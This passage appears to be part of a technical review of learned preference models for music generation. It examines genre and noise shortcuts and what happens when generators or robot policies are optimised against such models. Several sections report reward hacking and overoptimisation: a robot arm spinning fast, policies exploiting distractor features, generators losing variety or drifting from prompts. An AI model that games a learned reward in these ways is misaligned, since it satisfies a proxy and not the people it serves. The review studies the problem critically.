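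The drop is also modest. It is about as large as the drop from adding noise at 20 dB, and it gives the forward version only a 65% chance of winning. I expect people would prefer the forward version more often than that, but nobody tested this with listeners. With only eight clips and no figures for each one, it is hard to know how consistent the effect was. If the drops varied as much from clip to clip as the scores of the 20 reference clips, which had a standard deviation of 0.66, the standard error of the average drop would be about 0.23.

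Cutting the same clips from ten seconds to one lowered the mean score by 0.65, about as much as reversing them. Slowing a clip down makes it longer, which could itself change the score, so a test of tempo on TuneJury would need to keep the length fixed.

### Displaced notes and shuffled segments

Neither team moved individual notes, changed chords or shuffled bars, although these changes would test structure more directly. Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025) made changes similar to the first two in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*. They took music stored as lists of notes and moved randomly chosen notes by up to six semitones in pitch and up to 0.2 seconds in time, raising the share of altered notes in steps from none to half. They then played the results through a software synthesizer, so the instruments and recording quality stayed the same.

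Huang and colleagues tested encoders rather than preference models. They measured the distance between each encoder's output for 5,000 altered clips and its output for real pop songs, and checked whether this distance grew with the damage. The table gives the Kendall correlation between damage and distance, which is 1 if more damage always means a greater distance and 0 if the two are unrelated. The last column uses music from a generator that worked in blocks and could refer back only to the previous block, so shorter blocks should make the music less coherent.

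| Encoder | Added noise | Displaced notes | Short memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen (medium) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MERT | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| CLAP | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| VGGish | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

Every encoder's output tracked noise perfectly, but the encoders differed widely on displaced notes. These figures are favourable, because Huang and colleagues chose the best settings for each encoder. With the most widely used distance measure, based on VGGish, the correlation for displaced notes was −0.69, so music with more wrong notes usually scored as closer to real songs.

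CLAP's poor result matters for TuneJury, which was about as accurate when it used only CLAP's description of the audio. It seems possible to reach 70% accuracy on today's preference data with features that only weakly reflect wrong notes and bad timing. This is uncertain because a head trained on ratings might pick out information that a general measure of distance obscures, and the two papers used different versions of CLAP.

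Huang and colleagues did not ask listeners to rate the damaged music either. They assumed the damage made it worse, which is much safer than assuming the same about transposition, since few listeners would prefer a pop song with half its notes moved at random. But they altered pitch and timing together, so the results do not show whether an encoder responded to rhythm or only to harmony. Random wrong notes also create dissonance, which affects the spectrum.

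In *When Noise Lowers The Loss*, Li, Liu and Wang (2026) shuffled segments of music and measured the loss of MusicGen, a text-to-music generator. The loss is high when the generator assigns a low probability to the sound that comes next. Shuffling segments of a few hundredths of a second raised the loss sharply. Shuffling segments of up to four seconds, or two bars at 120 beats per minute, hardly changed the overall loss, although it badly disrupted the form of the music.

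Li and colleagues had earlier inserted white noise into music, and the generator's loss jumped for about a tenth of a second and then settled. Shuffling longer segments creates fewer joins and so causes fewer jumps. The loss is not a preference score, and nobody seems to have published the same test on MuQ-Eval or TuneJury. But a preference model's score might also fall after shuffling because of the abrupt joins rather than the new order, so the cuts should be on bar lines and as smooth as possible.

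### Evidence of rhythm in the ratings

There is now some evidence that MusicEval's ratings contain information about rhythm. In *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?* (September 2026), Li, Liu and Wang ran MusicGen over 270 of the dataset's clips and recorded its loss and the entropy of its prediction for every fiftieth of a second. Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible continuations.

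They then measured how quickly each number rose and fell. A Fourier transform splits a curve into waves of different speeds, with magnitudes F(k), and the share of the variation in a band b is

P(b) = Σ |F(k)|² for k in b / Σ |F(k)|² for all k.

Clips whose entropy varied more at the rate of the beat, in cycles of a quarter of a second to a second, tended to have higher ratings (correlation about 0.41). So did clips whose loss varied more at slightly faster rates, in cycles of 80 to 250 milliseconds (about 0.48). Variation at the rate of phrases, over one to five seconds, was associated with lower ratings (−0.39). With 270 clips, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.41 is roughly 0.3 to 0.5, so these results are clearly not due to chance.

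Li and colleagues interpret the beat-rate result as a sign that a clear pulse matches the groove people perceive. That is plausible, but the experts may have been responding to something other than the pulse. The better generators may produce more music with drums, or cleaner recordings in which each hit stands out, and either would produce the same correlation. The negative result for phrases is not entirely separate evidence, because the shares add up to 1 and a clip with a larger share of its variation at the beat rate must have a smaller share elsewhere. Comparing clips of similar sound quality from the same generator would be a stronger test.

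The finding is about the ratings and does not show that MuQ-Eval, which was trained on the same dataset, uses this information. But if MuQ-Eval turned out to ignore rhythm, we could not simply assume that the experts' ratings contained no information about it.

Li and colleagues also trained a preference model on features from a sparse autoencoder applied to MusicGen. They asked a professional producer, who did not know how each feature related to the ratings, to describe the sounds that most strongly activated some of the features. The producer described the feature most strongly linked to low ratings as "random hi-freq noise." Another feature combined random percussion with harsh high frequencies, much like the worst drum loops in DeepDrummer's ranking. Bad rhythm and bad sound seem to occur together in ordinary generated music too, so researchers will have to separate them deliberately.

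## SongEval: genre as a stand-in for quality

A shortcut can be a broad property such as genre, as well as a low-level feature such as noise. Zhang and colleagues formally define a shortcut as something that helps predict a rating even after quality is fixed. They argue that SongEval, a widely used song-scoring model that shares its name with its training data, relies on genre in this way. They found that the model gives pop higher scores than jazz or classical music, and that its choices between genres differ from people's.

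### The songs and their ratings

*SongEval* (Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 2,399 full-length songs, most of them made by five AI generators. It also includes some real songs and obvious failures, such as off-pitch singing. Four people with musical training rated each song from 1 to 5 on coherence, memorability, vocal phrasing, clarity of structure and overall musicality. On held-out songs, the predictions of the best model trained on these ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the human ratings.

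Other researchers build on this work, so a bias in the model could spread. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026) used the dataset for training and the model as its baseline. *APEX* (Husain and Herremans, 2026) used the model's scores as training labels for about 211,000 songs.

One of the five scores is for clarity of structure. Zhang and colleagues found that every pair of the five scores has a correlation above 0.95, so the structure score adds little information to the musicality score. A high structure score therefore doesn't show that the model recognises structure. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and suggest that people hear a song as a whole.

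Vocal range, a much simpler measure, also predicts the ratings fairly well. It has a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' marks for structure and 0.75 with those for musicality. Yao and colleagues explain that vocal range is a good indicator of whether a song has any singing. Songs in which the singing failed probably got low marks for everything, which would help to explain why the five scores are so similar.

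### How much genre helps to predict a rating

Zhang and colleagues averaged the five ratings and compared genres. These are the five that they use in their later tests:

| Genre | Songs | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pop | 1,131 | 3.50 |
| Rock | 253 | 3.17 |
| Hip-hop | 287 | 2.90 |
| Classical | 262 | 2.73 |
| Jazz | 67 | 2.44 |

The experts may have been right to give the jazz lower marks, since AI generators may be worse at jazz than at pop. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) found that opera and ghazals (a form of South Asian song) from the generator Suno were closer to real pop than to reference recordings of their own genres. If so, a model that learned to score jazz lower would be accurate on generated songs but would underrate jazz by human musicians.

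The counts also depend heavily on who labelled the songs. Yao and colleagues count 459 pop songs and 133 jazz songs in the same dataset. They asked the generators for particular genres, so their table probably lists the genre requested. Zhang and colleagues may have labelled the songs by how they sound. If so, some of the extra pop songs in their count could be failed attempts at another genre.

In either case, genre cannot explain most of the model's success on these songs. The published errors and correlations imply that the ratings have a variance of about 1.3, and the differences between genre averages account for only about 0.11 of it. A model that used only genre would have a correlation of about 0.3 with the ratings, far below this model's 0.91. Some of its remaining success may come from recognising which generator made a song.

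Training still rewards some use of genre. Suppose the model can estimate a song's quality as m from everything else it hears. If quality and the errors in m both follow bell curves, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is

w × m + (1 − w) × (the genre's average rating),

where w is between 0 and 1 and is higher when m is more reliable. The reported accuracy implies that w is about 0.8 for SongEval's own songs. A pop song and a jazz song that otherwise seem equally good should then get scores about 0.2 points apart, because their genre averages differ by 1.06.

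### Scores for real recordings

Zhang and colleagues next scored real recordings from two public collections, 50 per genre from MTG-Jamendo and 100 per genre from M6. On MTG-Jamendo, pop averaged around 3.5 and jazz less than 2.5, and the gap on M6 was similar. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between genres with the variation within them, gave a p-value below 0.001.

They argue that this design reduces differences in production quality as well as in the number of songs. But taking equal numbers of songs from each genre does not make the recordings equally good, and nobody rated these recordings. Still, it would be surprising if jazz happened to be a full point worse than pop in two separate collections, as it was in the training data, so the model's scores probably depend on something correlated with genre.

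The ranking could reflect singing rather than genre. SongEval learned from songs with vocals, and one of its five scores is for vocal phrasing. Many jazz and classical recordings are instrumental, so a model that gave lower scores to music without vocals would produce the same ranking even if genre had no effect on its scores. This might also explain why the gap on real recordings is about five times the 0.2 points estimated above. Comparing only instrumental recordings, or only sung ones, would help separate the two explanations.

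The gap also seems to depend on the training data. Ma and colleagues report that their reward model tends to score classical, jazz and pop higher than electronic or experimental music. The two models scored different recordings, but because they treat jazz differently, it is less likely that both measure only quality.

### The model's choices against people's

Zhang and colleagues then used Ma and colleagues' dataset, in which people had chosen the more musical of two generated clips. For each pair of genres, they calculated how often people chose the clip from the first genre and how often the model scored that clip higher. If these rates differ, the model favours one genre more than people do.

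Suppose there are n pairs of a pop clip and a jazz clip. In a of them the model picks pop and people pick jazz, and in b of them the reverse happens. Then

model's win rate for pop − people's win rate for pop = (a − b) / n, and accuracy = 1 − (a + b) / n.

Errors in opposite directions cancel in the win rates but not in the accuracy. A model could match people's win rates exactly and still be wrong about every pair. The table gives both measures, before and after Zhang and colleagues retrained the model to reduce its bias:

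| First genre against second | People's win rate | Model's win rate | After retraining | Accuracy | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop – rock | 0.645 | 0.774 | 0.806 | 0.587 | 0.635 |
| Pop – hip-hop | 0.832 | 0.824 | 0.798 | 0.795 | 0.826 |
| Pop – jazz | 0.462 | 0.615 | 0.462 | 0.879 | 0.848 |
| Pop – classical | 0.675 | 0.807 | 0.843 | 0.709 | 0.696 |
| Rock – hip-hop | 0.893 | 0.643 | 0.679 | 0.695 | 0.712 |
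| Rock – jazz | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Rock – classical | 0.667 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.683 | 0.732 |
| Hip-hop – jazz | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.720 | 0.740 |
| Hip-hop – classical | 0.560 | 0.429 | 0.440 | 0.686 | 0.730 |
| Jazz – classical | 0.600 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.700 | 0.691 |

The original model favoured pop over rock, jazz and classical music more than people did, and favoured pop over hip-hop about as much as people did. This supports the claim that the model overrates pop.

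However, some of these samples may be very small. Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of pairs, but the two rates for pop against jazz match 8 and 6 wins out of 13. If there were only 13 pairs, people's true preference for pop could be from about 23% to 71%. The accuracy of 0.879 is impossible with 13 pairs but matches 29 out of 33, so they may have calculated it on a larger set. Pop against jazz is also an odd example of the model's failure, because its accuracy is the highest in the table.

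The other comparisons fit the explanation less well. If the model had learned the genre averages in its training data, it should favour the genre with the higher average more than people do, but this happens in only five of the ten comparisons. Rock has the second-highest average of the five genres, yet the model gave it fewer wins than people did against every other genre. Classical music has the second-lowest average, and the model gave it more wins than people did against every genre except pop.

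Accuracy does not suggest a large genre problem either. The model's preferences matched people's on 71.3% of pairs from different genres and 66.9% of pairs from the same genre, where a genre shortcut cannot help or hurt. Clips from different genres may be easier to compare, which could hide some harm from the shortcut, but the within-genre result shows that the model can predict preferences without it. Inconsistency in the human labels also limits how high these figures could go. When annotators rated Ma and colleagues' 500 test pairs again, their choices on musicality matched the original ones only 75.2% of the time.

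People might also choose pop less often than the model does because they take the prompt into account. The two clips in each pair came from the same prompt, so they differ in genre only when the generators interpreted it differently. If the prompt asks for jazz and one generator produces pop, a listener may prefer the clip that fits the request. SongEval does not receive the prompt, so it would seem to overrate pop even if its ratings of the music were accurate.

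Zhang and colleagues also tested a second set of pairs, labeled by Qwen3-Omni, one of the audio-language judges, rather than by people. The gaps there are much larger, with pop beating jazz 79.5% of the time according to the model and 24.9% according to the labels. But Qwen3-Omni matched only 60.4% of people's choices on Ma and colleagues' test pairs, so the second set mostly shows that the two models rank genres differently.

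### Similarity to pop

In the last step of the diagnosis, Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell pop from other music and used its output to measure how much a recording resembles pop. The rank correlation between this measure and SongEval's score was 0.81 on MTG-Jamendo and 0.88 on M6.

These correlations are high, but they do not show that the model uses similarity to pop. Clear singing and a polished mix could raise both the score and the classifier's pop probability. The method may also make a high correlation more likely, because the classifier seems to work from SongEval's own internal features, which were trained to predict the rating. If the only feature were the score itself, any classifier whose pop probability rose with the score would have a perfect rank correlation with it.

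Researchers could test whether the model uses genre by having musicians record the same songs in pop and jazz arrangements and asking listeners to rate both versions. If listeners rated the versions equally but SongEval scored the pop versions higher, that would be much better evidence of a shortcut.

### Retraining the model

Zhang and colleagues made two changes to SongEval's usual loss, which is the average of the songs' squared errors. One was to cube each squared error before averaging, so a song with twice the squared error of another adds eight times as much to the loss. This gives more weight to songs that the model predicts badly, including those that don't follow the usual pattern for their genre.

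They also added a penalty for unequal errors between genres. For each genre, the penalty is

(1 + |D|) × (E_genre − E_all)²,

where E_genre is the genre's average error in the current batch, E_all is a running average over all songs, and D is the difference between the genre's own running average and E_all. A genre that has been unusually easy or hard to predict therefore gets more weight.

A model can have equal errors across genres and still rely on genre. For example, if ratings varied equally within each genre, a model that gave every song its genre's average rating would have the same average error in every genre, even though its predictions depended only on genre.

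Retraining raised accuracy on the human choices from 68.7% to 71.5%. Using only the new error term gave 69.9%, and using only the genre penalty gave 70.5%, so both seem to have helped. But accuracy rose by 3.4 points for pairs from the same genre and 2.2 points for pairs from different genres. If the main benefit had come from removing a genre shortcut, we would expect the larger gain on pairs from different genres.

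The win rates lead to a similar conclusion. The model's rate for pop against jazz now matches people's exactly, although its accuracy fell slightly. In the other three comparisons with pop, the model's rate moved further from people's, and it now favours pop over rock and classical music even more. Across all ten comparisons, the average gap between the model's rate and people's fell only from 0.149 to 0.138.

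The correlation with similarity to pop fell to 0.62 on MTG-Jamendo and 0.68 on M6. These figures appear to compare the average scores of ten genres rather than individual recordings, based on Zhang and colleagues' description of their measures. With only ten genres, a correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. The retrained model predicts people's choices better, but there is little evidence that the improvement comes from relying less on genre.

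### Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics

Audiobox Aesthetics, another widely used preference model, was trained mostly on different material. For *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*, Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 158 people for about 97,000 clips of speech, music and other sounds, none of them AI-generated. The model gives separate scores for production quality, production complexity, enjoyment, and usefulness to someone making content. The team equalised the clips' loudness before the raters heard them, which removed loudness as a possible shortcut.

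The four scores had correlations of 0.75 to 0.91 with people's ratings of the same qualities for natural music, but only 0.56 to 0.71 for PAM, the mostly AI-generated set on which MuQ-Eval did poorly. Tjandra and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the training data contained no generated audio.

Researchers have also tested how often Audiobox Aesthetics picks the clip that people find more musical. The table combines results from Ma and colleagues with those from Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences*, who used MusicPrefs, one of TuneJury's training datasets:

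| Score | Music Arena (1,340 pairs) | Ma and colleagues' test set (500 pairs) | MusicPrefs (2,049 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobox enjoyment | 64.3% | 71.8% | 60.4% |
| Audiobox usefulness | 67.8% | 71.4% | 62.3% |
| Audiobox production quality | 67.5% | 73.8% | 59.6% |
| Audiobox complexity | 58.7% | 59.0% | 48.3% |
| SongEval | 73.9% | 72.4% | – |

On Ma and colleagues' test set, the score for production quality predicted musicality as well as SongEval did. The raters behind this score were told to consider only technical matters, such as distortion and the balance of frequencies. The score may also reflect other qualities, but a model can apparently do well on this test without being trained to judge musicality.

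*MuseCritic* (Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared SongEval with Audiobox on 733 pairs of songs from Music Arena. SongEval did slightly better, predicting 70.8% of the choices, while the average of the four Audiobox scores predicted 68.5%.

Li and colleagues found that Audiobox's correlation with human ratings varied far more between datasets, from 0.62 for usefulness on MusicEval to 0.04 on MusicPrefs. The 0.04 probably understates the model's performance. MusicPrefs has only one comparison per clip, so they based each clip's rating mainly on its generator's overall record. A model could predict many of the individual choices and still correlate poorly with these ratings.

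Some evidence suggests that Audiobox's scores vary with the kind of music. *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* grouped clips by their descriptions and found that those with tags such as "punchy kick" or "synth" tended to get higher complexity scores, while the other three scores varied comparatively little. The complexity score is meant to reflect how many components a recording has, which naturally differs between kinds of music, so *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (2025) goes too far in citing this pattern as a sign that aesthetic predictors favour certain content.

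Nobody seems to have compared Audiobox's win rates between genres with people's. *SMART* (Jonason, Casini and Sturm, 2025) used Audiobox to score short excerpts from 11 piano recordings. A live jazz performance by Oscar Peterson got the second-highest score for enjoyment, just behind a Chopin waltz. This doesn't suggest a penalty for jazz, but one excerpt per recording is very little evidence, and there was no pop for comparison. Silence scored 6.74 out of 10 for production quality, slightly more than a recording of a Mozart sonata.

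## Optimising against a preference model: simulated tasks and a piano generator

Most of the tests so far scored existing music. Training a generator to raise a preference model's score is a harsher test, because the generator can find high-scoring outputs unlike anything the raters heard. If those outputs are bad, their flaws often show what the preference model was rewarding.

DeepDrummer's search optimised mildly against its critics, and people liked only 54% of the loops that the critics scored at 0.95 or more. Optimising harder can cause overoptimisation, where the learned score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. This is easiest to measure in simulated tasks, where a formula defines real quality.

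### Three robot tasks with a known reward

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on the person's arm.

They first trained an expert on the true reward and made it act at random some of the time, which gave 324 attempts of varying quality. A program compared all 52,326 pairs of attempts and labelled the one with the higher true reward in each pair as preferred. They then trained a small network on these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. Finally, they trained a new policy (a rule for choosing the robot's next action) by trial and error over a million steps to maximise the network's score. Each pair of numbers in the table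 gives the result for this new policy first, then the result for a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

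The new policies did badly at the tasks, but the learned rewards scored them above the policies that succeeded. So the trial-and-error training had worked, and the learned rewards were at fault.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network also received eight distractor features, including the speeds of the two joints. Speed happened to correlate slightly with reward in the training attempts, so the network gave it a small positive weight. If each unit of speed adds 0.1 to the score and speeds in the training attempts vary by 5 units, speed can change a score by at most 0.5 and will rarely reverse a comparison, but a policy that reaches a speed of 500 gains 50 points.

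Removing the distractors greatly improved the Reacher policy but did not help in Feeding, where the main error involved a feature that the network should use. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values when the spoon is behind the mouth. The distance term in the true reward is roughly −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. In most training attempts, the spoon approached from the front, where |d| = d, so the network could learn −d instead. The two are equal until the spoon reaches the mouth, but −d keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the person's head.

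A drum critic could make the same kind of mistake. If most of the loops it trained on were cluttered, it might learn that fewer hits are always better, and a search for high scores would then produce nearly empty bars.

### When more accurate rewards worked worse

A preference model's accuracy on held-out pairs did not reliably predict how the policies would behave. Tien and colleagues simulated a rater who sometimes chose the worse attempt, which made about 3% of the labels wrong. Accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were much worse. One set of preference models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models trained on less data that had 98.5% accuracy.

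More data helped in Feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. A different version of the Feeding reward, apparently with a larger network, reached 97%. In a running task where the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was also roughly right once it was trained on enough data. Preference learning can therefore work in these simulations, but held-out accuracy does not show whether it has worked.

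Missing information caused another failure. When the Feeding network could not observe the food, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so it was the reward model that needed this information. Music models have similar limits. Audiobox Aesthetics processes ten seconds at a time, so its score cannot reflect how a theme develops over a minute.

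Itch Scratching is the closest parallel to rhythm. A scratch requires contact near the right spot, some distance from the previous contact, without too much force. The network received all the measurements needed to detect a scratch but did not learn to combine them. When Tien and colleagues added a single input indicating whether a scratch had occurred, performance improved dramatically. They suspect that a few variables that correlated with reward throughout an attempt were easier for the network to use. Rhythm also depends on a combination of events, so a drum critic may have the same difficulty.

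Tien and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first penalised behaviour that a second network, the discriminator, could distinguish from the training attempts. This worsened the results because the policy learned to exploit the discriminator too. The second repeatedly collected preferences on the latest policy's own attempts, much as DeepDrummer collects ratings of its latest loops. The policies were still poor after 50 rounds, though they call this experiment preliminary.

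### Looking for the shortcut directly

Two years earlier, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, had tried to find such faults without first training a policy. Their networks learned from the true reward rather than from preferences, which should have made the task easier. To see which pixels a network relied on, they computed a saliency map, which shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

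In one simple game, the player had to reach a goal block in one of two corners. The network received a picture from before each move and one from after it. It needed the first to find the block and the second to check whether the player now covered it, but the saliency map showed that it used almost only the second. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave a reward whenever no goal block was visible. This rule works in ordinary play because the player hides the block on reaching it. They tested the guess with artificial pictures. The output was close to 1, as if the player had won, when they erased the block, and close to 0 when they showed two blocks with the player on one of them.

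They also found that a reward network for the Atari game Seaquest relied mainly on the score display. In Breakout, where the display updates one step too late to help, the network used the ball's position.

But a wrong rule does not always cause bad behaviour. In a version of the simple game with goals in both corners, the network's outputs were far from the true reward, yet a policy trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The network's output was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly lower for every other position, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Removing the Seaquest score made that network's outputs much noisier, but a policy trained on them earned 58% as much as one trained on the true reward, up from 41% when the score was visible.

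Optimisation has the opposite weakness, because it can fail to reveal a shortcut that works in the policy's training environment. In CoinRun, a game that *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses as an example, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. A policy that has only learned to run right therefore looks the same as one that has learned to reach the coin, unless the coin is moved.

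Saliency maps are also easy to overinterpret. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used them to explain game-playing agents and found that many of the explanations were subjective or impossible to refute. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing them, as Michaud and colleagues did with their artificial pictures.

### Adding reasons to preferences

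More recent work tries to prevent these shortcuts by collecting more informative labels. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who always prefers a robot to pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. The choices alone cannot show whether the person cares about size or colour, but the comment "because it picks up the large box" shows that size is the reason.

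Their method turns the comment into a list of numbers ψ and the robot's behaviour into another list φ. It then splits φ into a part that lies along ψ,

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ,

and a remainder. Training makes the first part account for the person's choice and discourages the remainder from doing so. Hwang and colleagues tested the method with the colours swapped and report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods under such changes. On new tasks, the resulting policies performed up to twice as well.

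These are best-case figures, and the method depends on people knowing and stating their real reasons. Still, it builds on Alain and colleagues' suggestion for DeepDrummer of asking users why they disliked a loop.

### SMART: raising a piano generator's enjoyment score

In *SMART*, Jonason and colleagues optimised a piano generator against the enjoyment score from Audiobox Aesthetics. The generator writes MIDI, a format that lists each note's pitch, timing and velocity, or how hard the key is struck. They first trained it on about 217,000 files of piano music and then repeated these steps 200 times:

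1. Choose eight random combinations of tempo and time signature, and generate eight pieces for each.
2. Turn all 64 pieces into audio with the same sampled Yamaha piano, and crop them to ten seconds.
3. Get each piece's enjoyment score r from Audiobox.
4. Compare it with the other pieces for the same prompt by computing A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
5. Make the notes in pieces with a positive A more probable and those in pieces with a negative A less probable.

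A penalty limited how far the generator's note probabilities could move from the original ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

Every piece used the same piano, so the generator could not raise its score through a better instrument or a cleaner recording. Audiobox's score depends a good deal on the instrument. When Jonason and colleagues rendered the same ten pieces with five sampled pianos, the average enjoyment score ranged from 5.35 to 6.60.

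They then compared 1,000 pieces generated before the tuning with 1,000 generated after it. The tuned generator more often played several notes at once, used more low notes and a wider range of pitches, and left almost no beats empty. Its velocities were lower on average but varied more within a piece. It also seemed to use more notes from outside the scale.

### Musical improvements and surface changes

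In the listening test, 14 people from a computer science department rated 30 excerpts for enjoyment, half from each version of the generator. The original averaged about 4.1 out of 10 and the tuned version about 5.3, a rise of 1.2 points (95% interval 0.6 to 1.8). The sample is small and unrepresentative, but the improvement is clear enough to show that the tuning did more than exploit errors in Audiobox.

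It is much harder to tell whether the music's structure improved, because nearly all the measured changes concern the number of notes, their pitch or how hard the keys are struck. Shuffling the bars of a piece would not change these measures. The tuned pieces may have better melodies or rhythms, but the published measures would not show it.

The drop in empty beats probably explains some of the higher ratings. The original generator sometimes produced very few notes, and Jonason and colleagues noticed fewer pauses when they listened to the tuned pieces. Audiobox gives silence 3.24 for enjoyment, against at least 5.96 for each of the 11 piano recordings they scored, so filling gaps is an easy way to raise the score. Filling a gap improves a piece that has stopped for no reason. But pianists also use rests deliberately, and a generator that almost never leaves a beat empty may have learned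 to avoid silence without learning where rests belong.

Lower velocities and pitches look more like surface changes. Softly struck and low piano notes generally sound less bright, so the tuned generator may have learned to produce a mellower sound from a fixed instrument. The wider range of velocities is more plausibly a musical change, because some of the original pieces had no variation in loudness, but it could also come from accents on random notes. More notes at once may or may not mean fuller harmony.

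A second listening test could separate these explanations. Jonason and colleagues could lower the pitches and velocities of the original pieces and fill their gaps, without otherwise changing the notes. If listeners liked these versions as much as the tuned pieces, surface changes would be enough to explain the improvement. They could also shuffle the bars of the tuned pieces to see how much listeners' enjoyment depends on the order of the bars.

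The tuned pieces often scored higher than recordings by professional pianists. Jonason and colleagues do not think the tuned pieces are better, and treat this as a limitation of Audiobox. Nobody rated the recordings in the same listening test, but people who gave the tuned pieces about 5 out of 10 would probably not prefer them to Vladimir Ashkenazy playing Chopin.

### Loss of variety

Jonason and colleagues also ran the tuning for 1,000 rounds without the KL penalty. The scores rose further, but the pieces became much more alike. The average of the notes in 1,000 varied pieces is blurred, because the notes fall in different places. After the longer tuning, the average showed distinct patterns, so many pieces had the same notes at the same times.

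Scoring each piece separately does not stop the generator from losing variety. If one kind of piece scores highest, the generator gets the best average score by always writing that kind. No listeners rated the pieces from the longer run, so we know that the generator lost variety but not whether individual pieces became less enjoyable.

A similar problem occurs in live accompaniment, where a model plays chords to a melody without knowing what comes next. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) found that such a model learned to repeat simple chords that fitted the melody. Its reward measured how well the chords and melody went together and did not come from human ratings. The repeated chords did fit, so the reward was accurate on this point, but it did not account for variety.

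A KL penalty was not enough to prevent the repetition, so Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that learned to tell the model's chords from those in real music. They rewarded the model for chords that the discriminator classified as real. This made the accompaniment more varied and improved its harmony. Unlike the fixed discriminator that failed in the robot tasks, this one kept learning as the policy trained, which probably made it harder to exploit.

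### TuneJury: improvement in one generator and drift in another

Kim and colleagues optimised the starting noise of two text-to-music generators against TuneJury, leaving the generators unchanged. Both generators turn random noise into music in eight steps. The researchers generated a clip, scored it, and calculated how to change the noise to raise the score. They did this five times for each prompt.

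| Measure | TangoFlux (100 prompts) | SAO-small (30 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| TuneJury score | −0.98 → 0.58 | 0.16 → 0.40 |
| Distance from real music (lower is better) | 4.26 → 2.05 | 1.07 → 1.57 |
| Match with the prompt (higher is better) | 0.150 → 0.193 | 0.196 → 0.189 |
| Prompts with a higher score | 100 | 19 |

TangoFlux improved on all the measures. SAO-small's score also rose, but its clips became less similar to a reference set of 706 real recordings and matched their prompts slightly less well. Kim and colleagues suggest that TangoFlux had more room to improve because it started with much lower scores, while raising SAO-small's score made other qualities worse.

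That is plausible, but the evidence of drift is weak. SAO-small had only 30 prompts, and the change in prompt match is tiny. Kim and colleagues also warn that SAO-small's distance from real music can rise or fall depending on the version of the generator's software.

The improvement in TangoFlux is also less certain than it looks, because the other two measures are not independent of TuneJury. The distance measure uses the encoder MERT, the prompt-match measure uses the encoder CLAP, and TuneJury takes its input from both. Changing the noise to raise TuneJury's score could therefore affect these measures without making the music sound better. Kim and colleagues did not ask listeners to compare the clips from before and after the change.

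In another experiment, they repeatedly trained a third generator on the 10% of its own clips that TuneJury scored highest. After one round, the average score rose from −0.26 to −0.10, but the clips moved further from real music. After three rounds, the average score had fallen to −0.43. This differs from ordinary overoptimisation, where the learned score keeps rising. Repeated training on a narrow selection of its own clips seems to have damaged the generator.

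The trade-off between TuneJury's score and the distance from real music is not independent evidence that TuneJury measures real preferences, though Kim and colleagues argue that it is. A score that only counted loud bass notes would probably produce the same trade-off, since pushing it high enough would also make the clips less like real music.

Other projects have checked their results with more independent measures. Zhuang and colleagues used MuseCritic to train a song generator, which improved on all five SongEval scores and all four Audiobox scores. The Audiobox scores are the better evidence, because Audiobox was trained on different ratings. *DRAGON* (2025) trained an aesthetics model on 2,301 ratings from 63 people and used it both as a reward and to evaluate generators trained on other rewards. The second use avoids judging a generator by the score it was trained to raise.

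### MusicRL: when to stop

Cideron and colleagues found that MusicRL could overoptimise its user-preference reward in fewer than 2,000 training steps, whereas the rewards for text match and sound quality took around 10,000 steps to optimise. The text-match score had fallen only from 0.58 to 0.55 in the version they selected, but it fell drastically with further training. This agrees with their ablation, in which the reward model predicted users' choices just as well without the prompt. If the reward hardly depends on the prompt, the generator can drift away from the prompt with little loss of reward.

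When the researchers trained the piano generator on sound quality alone, the user-preference score began to fall after about 10,000 steps, so the reward model was not measuring only sound quality. They chose which versions to keep partly by listening, a sensible precaution because any automatic score can be misleading.

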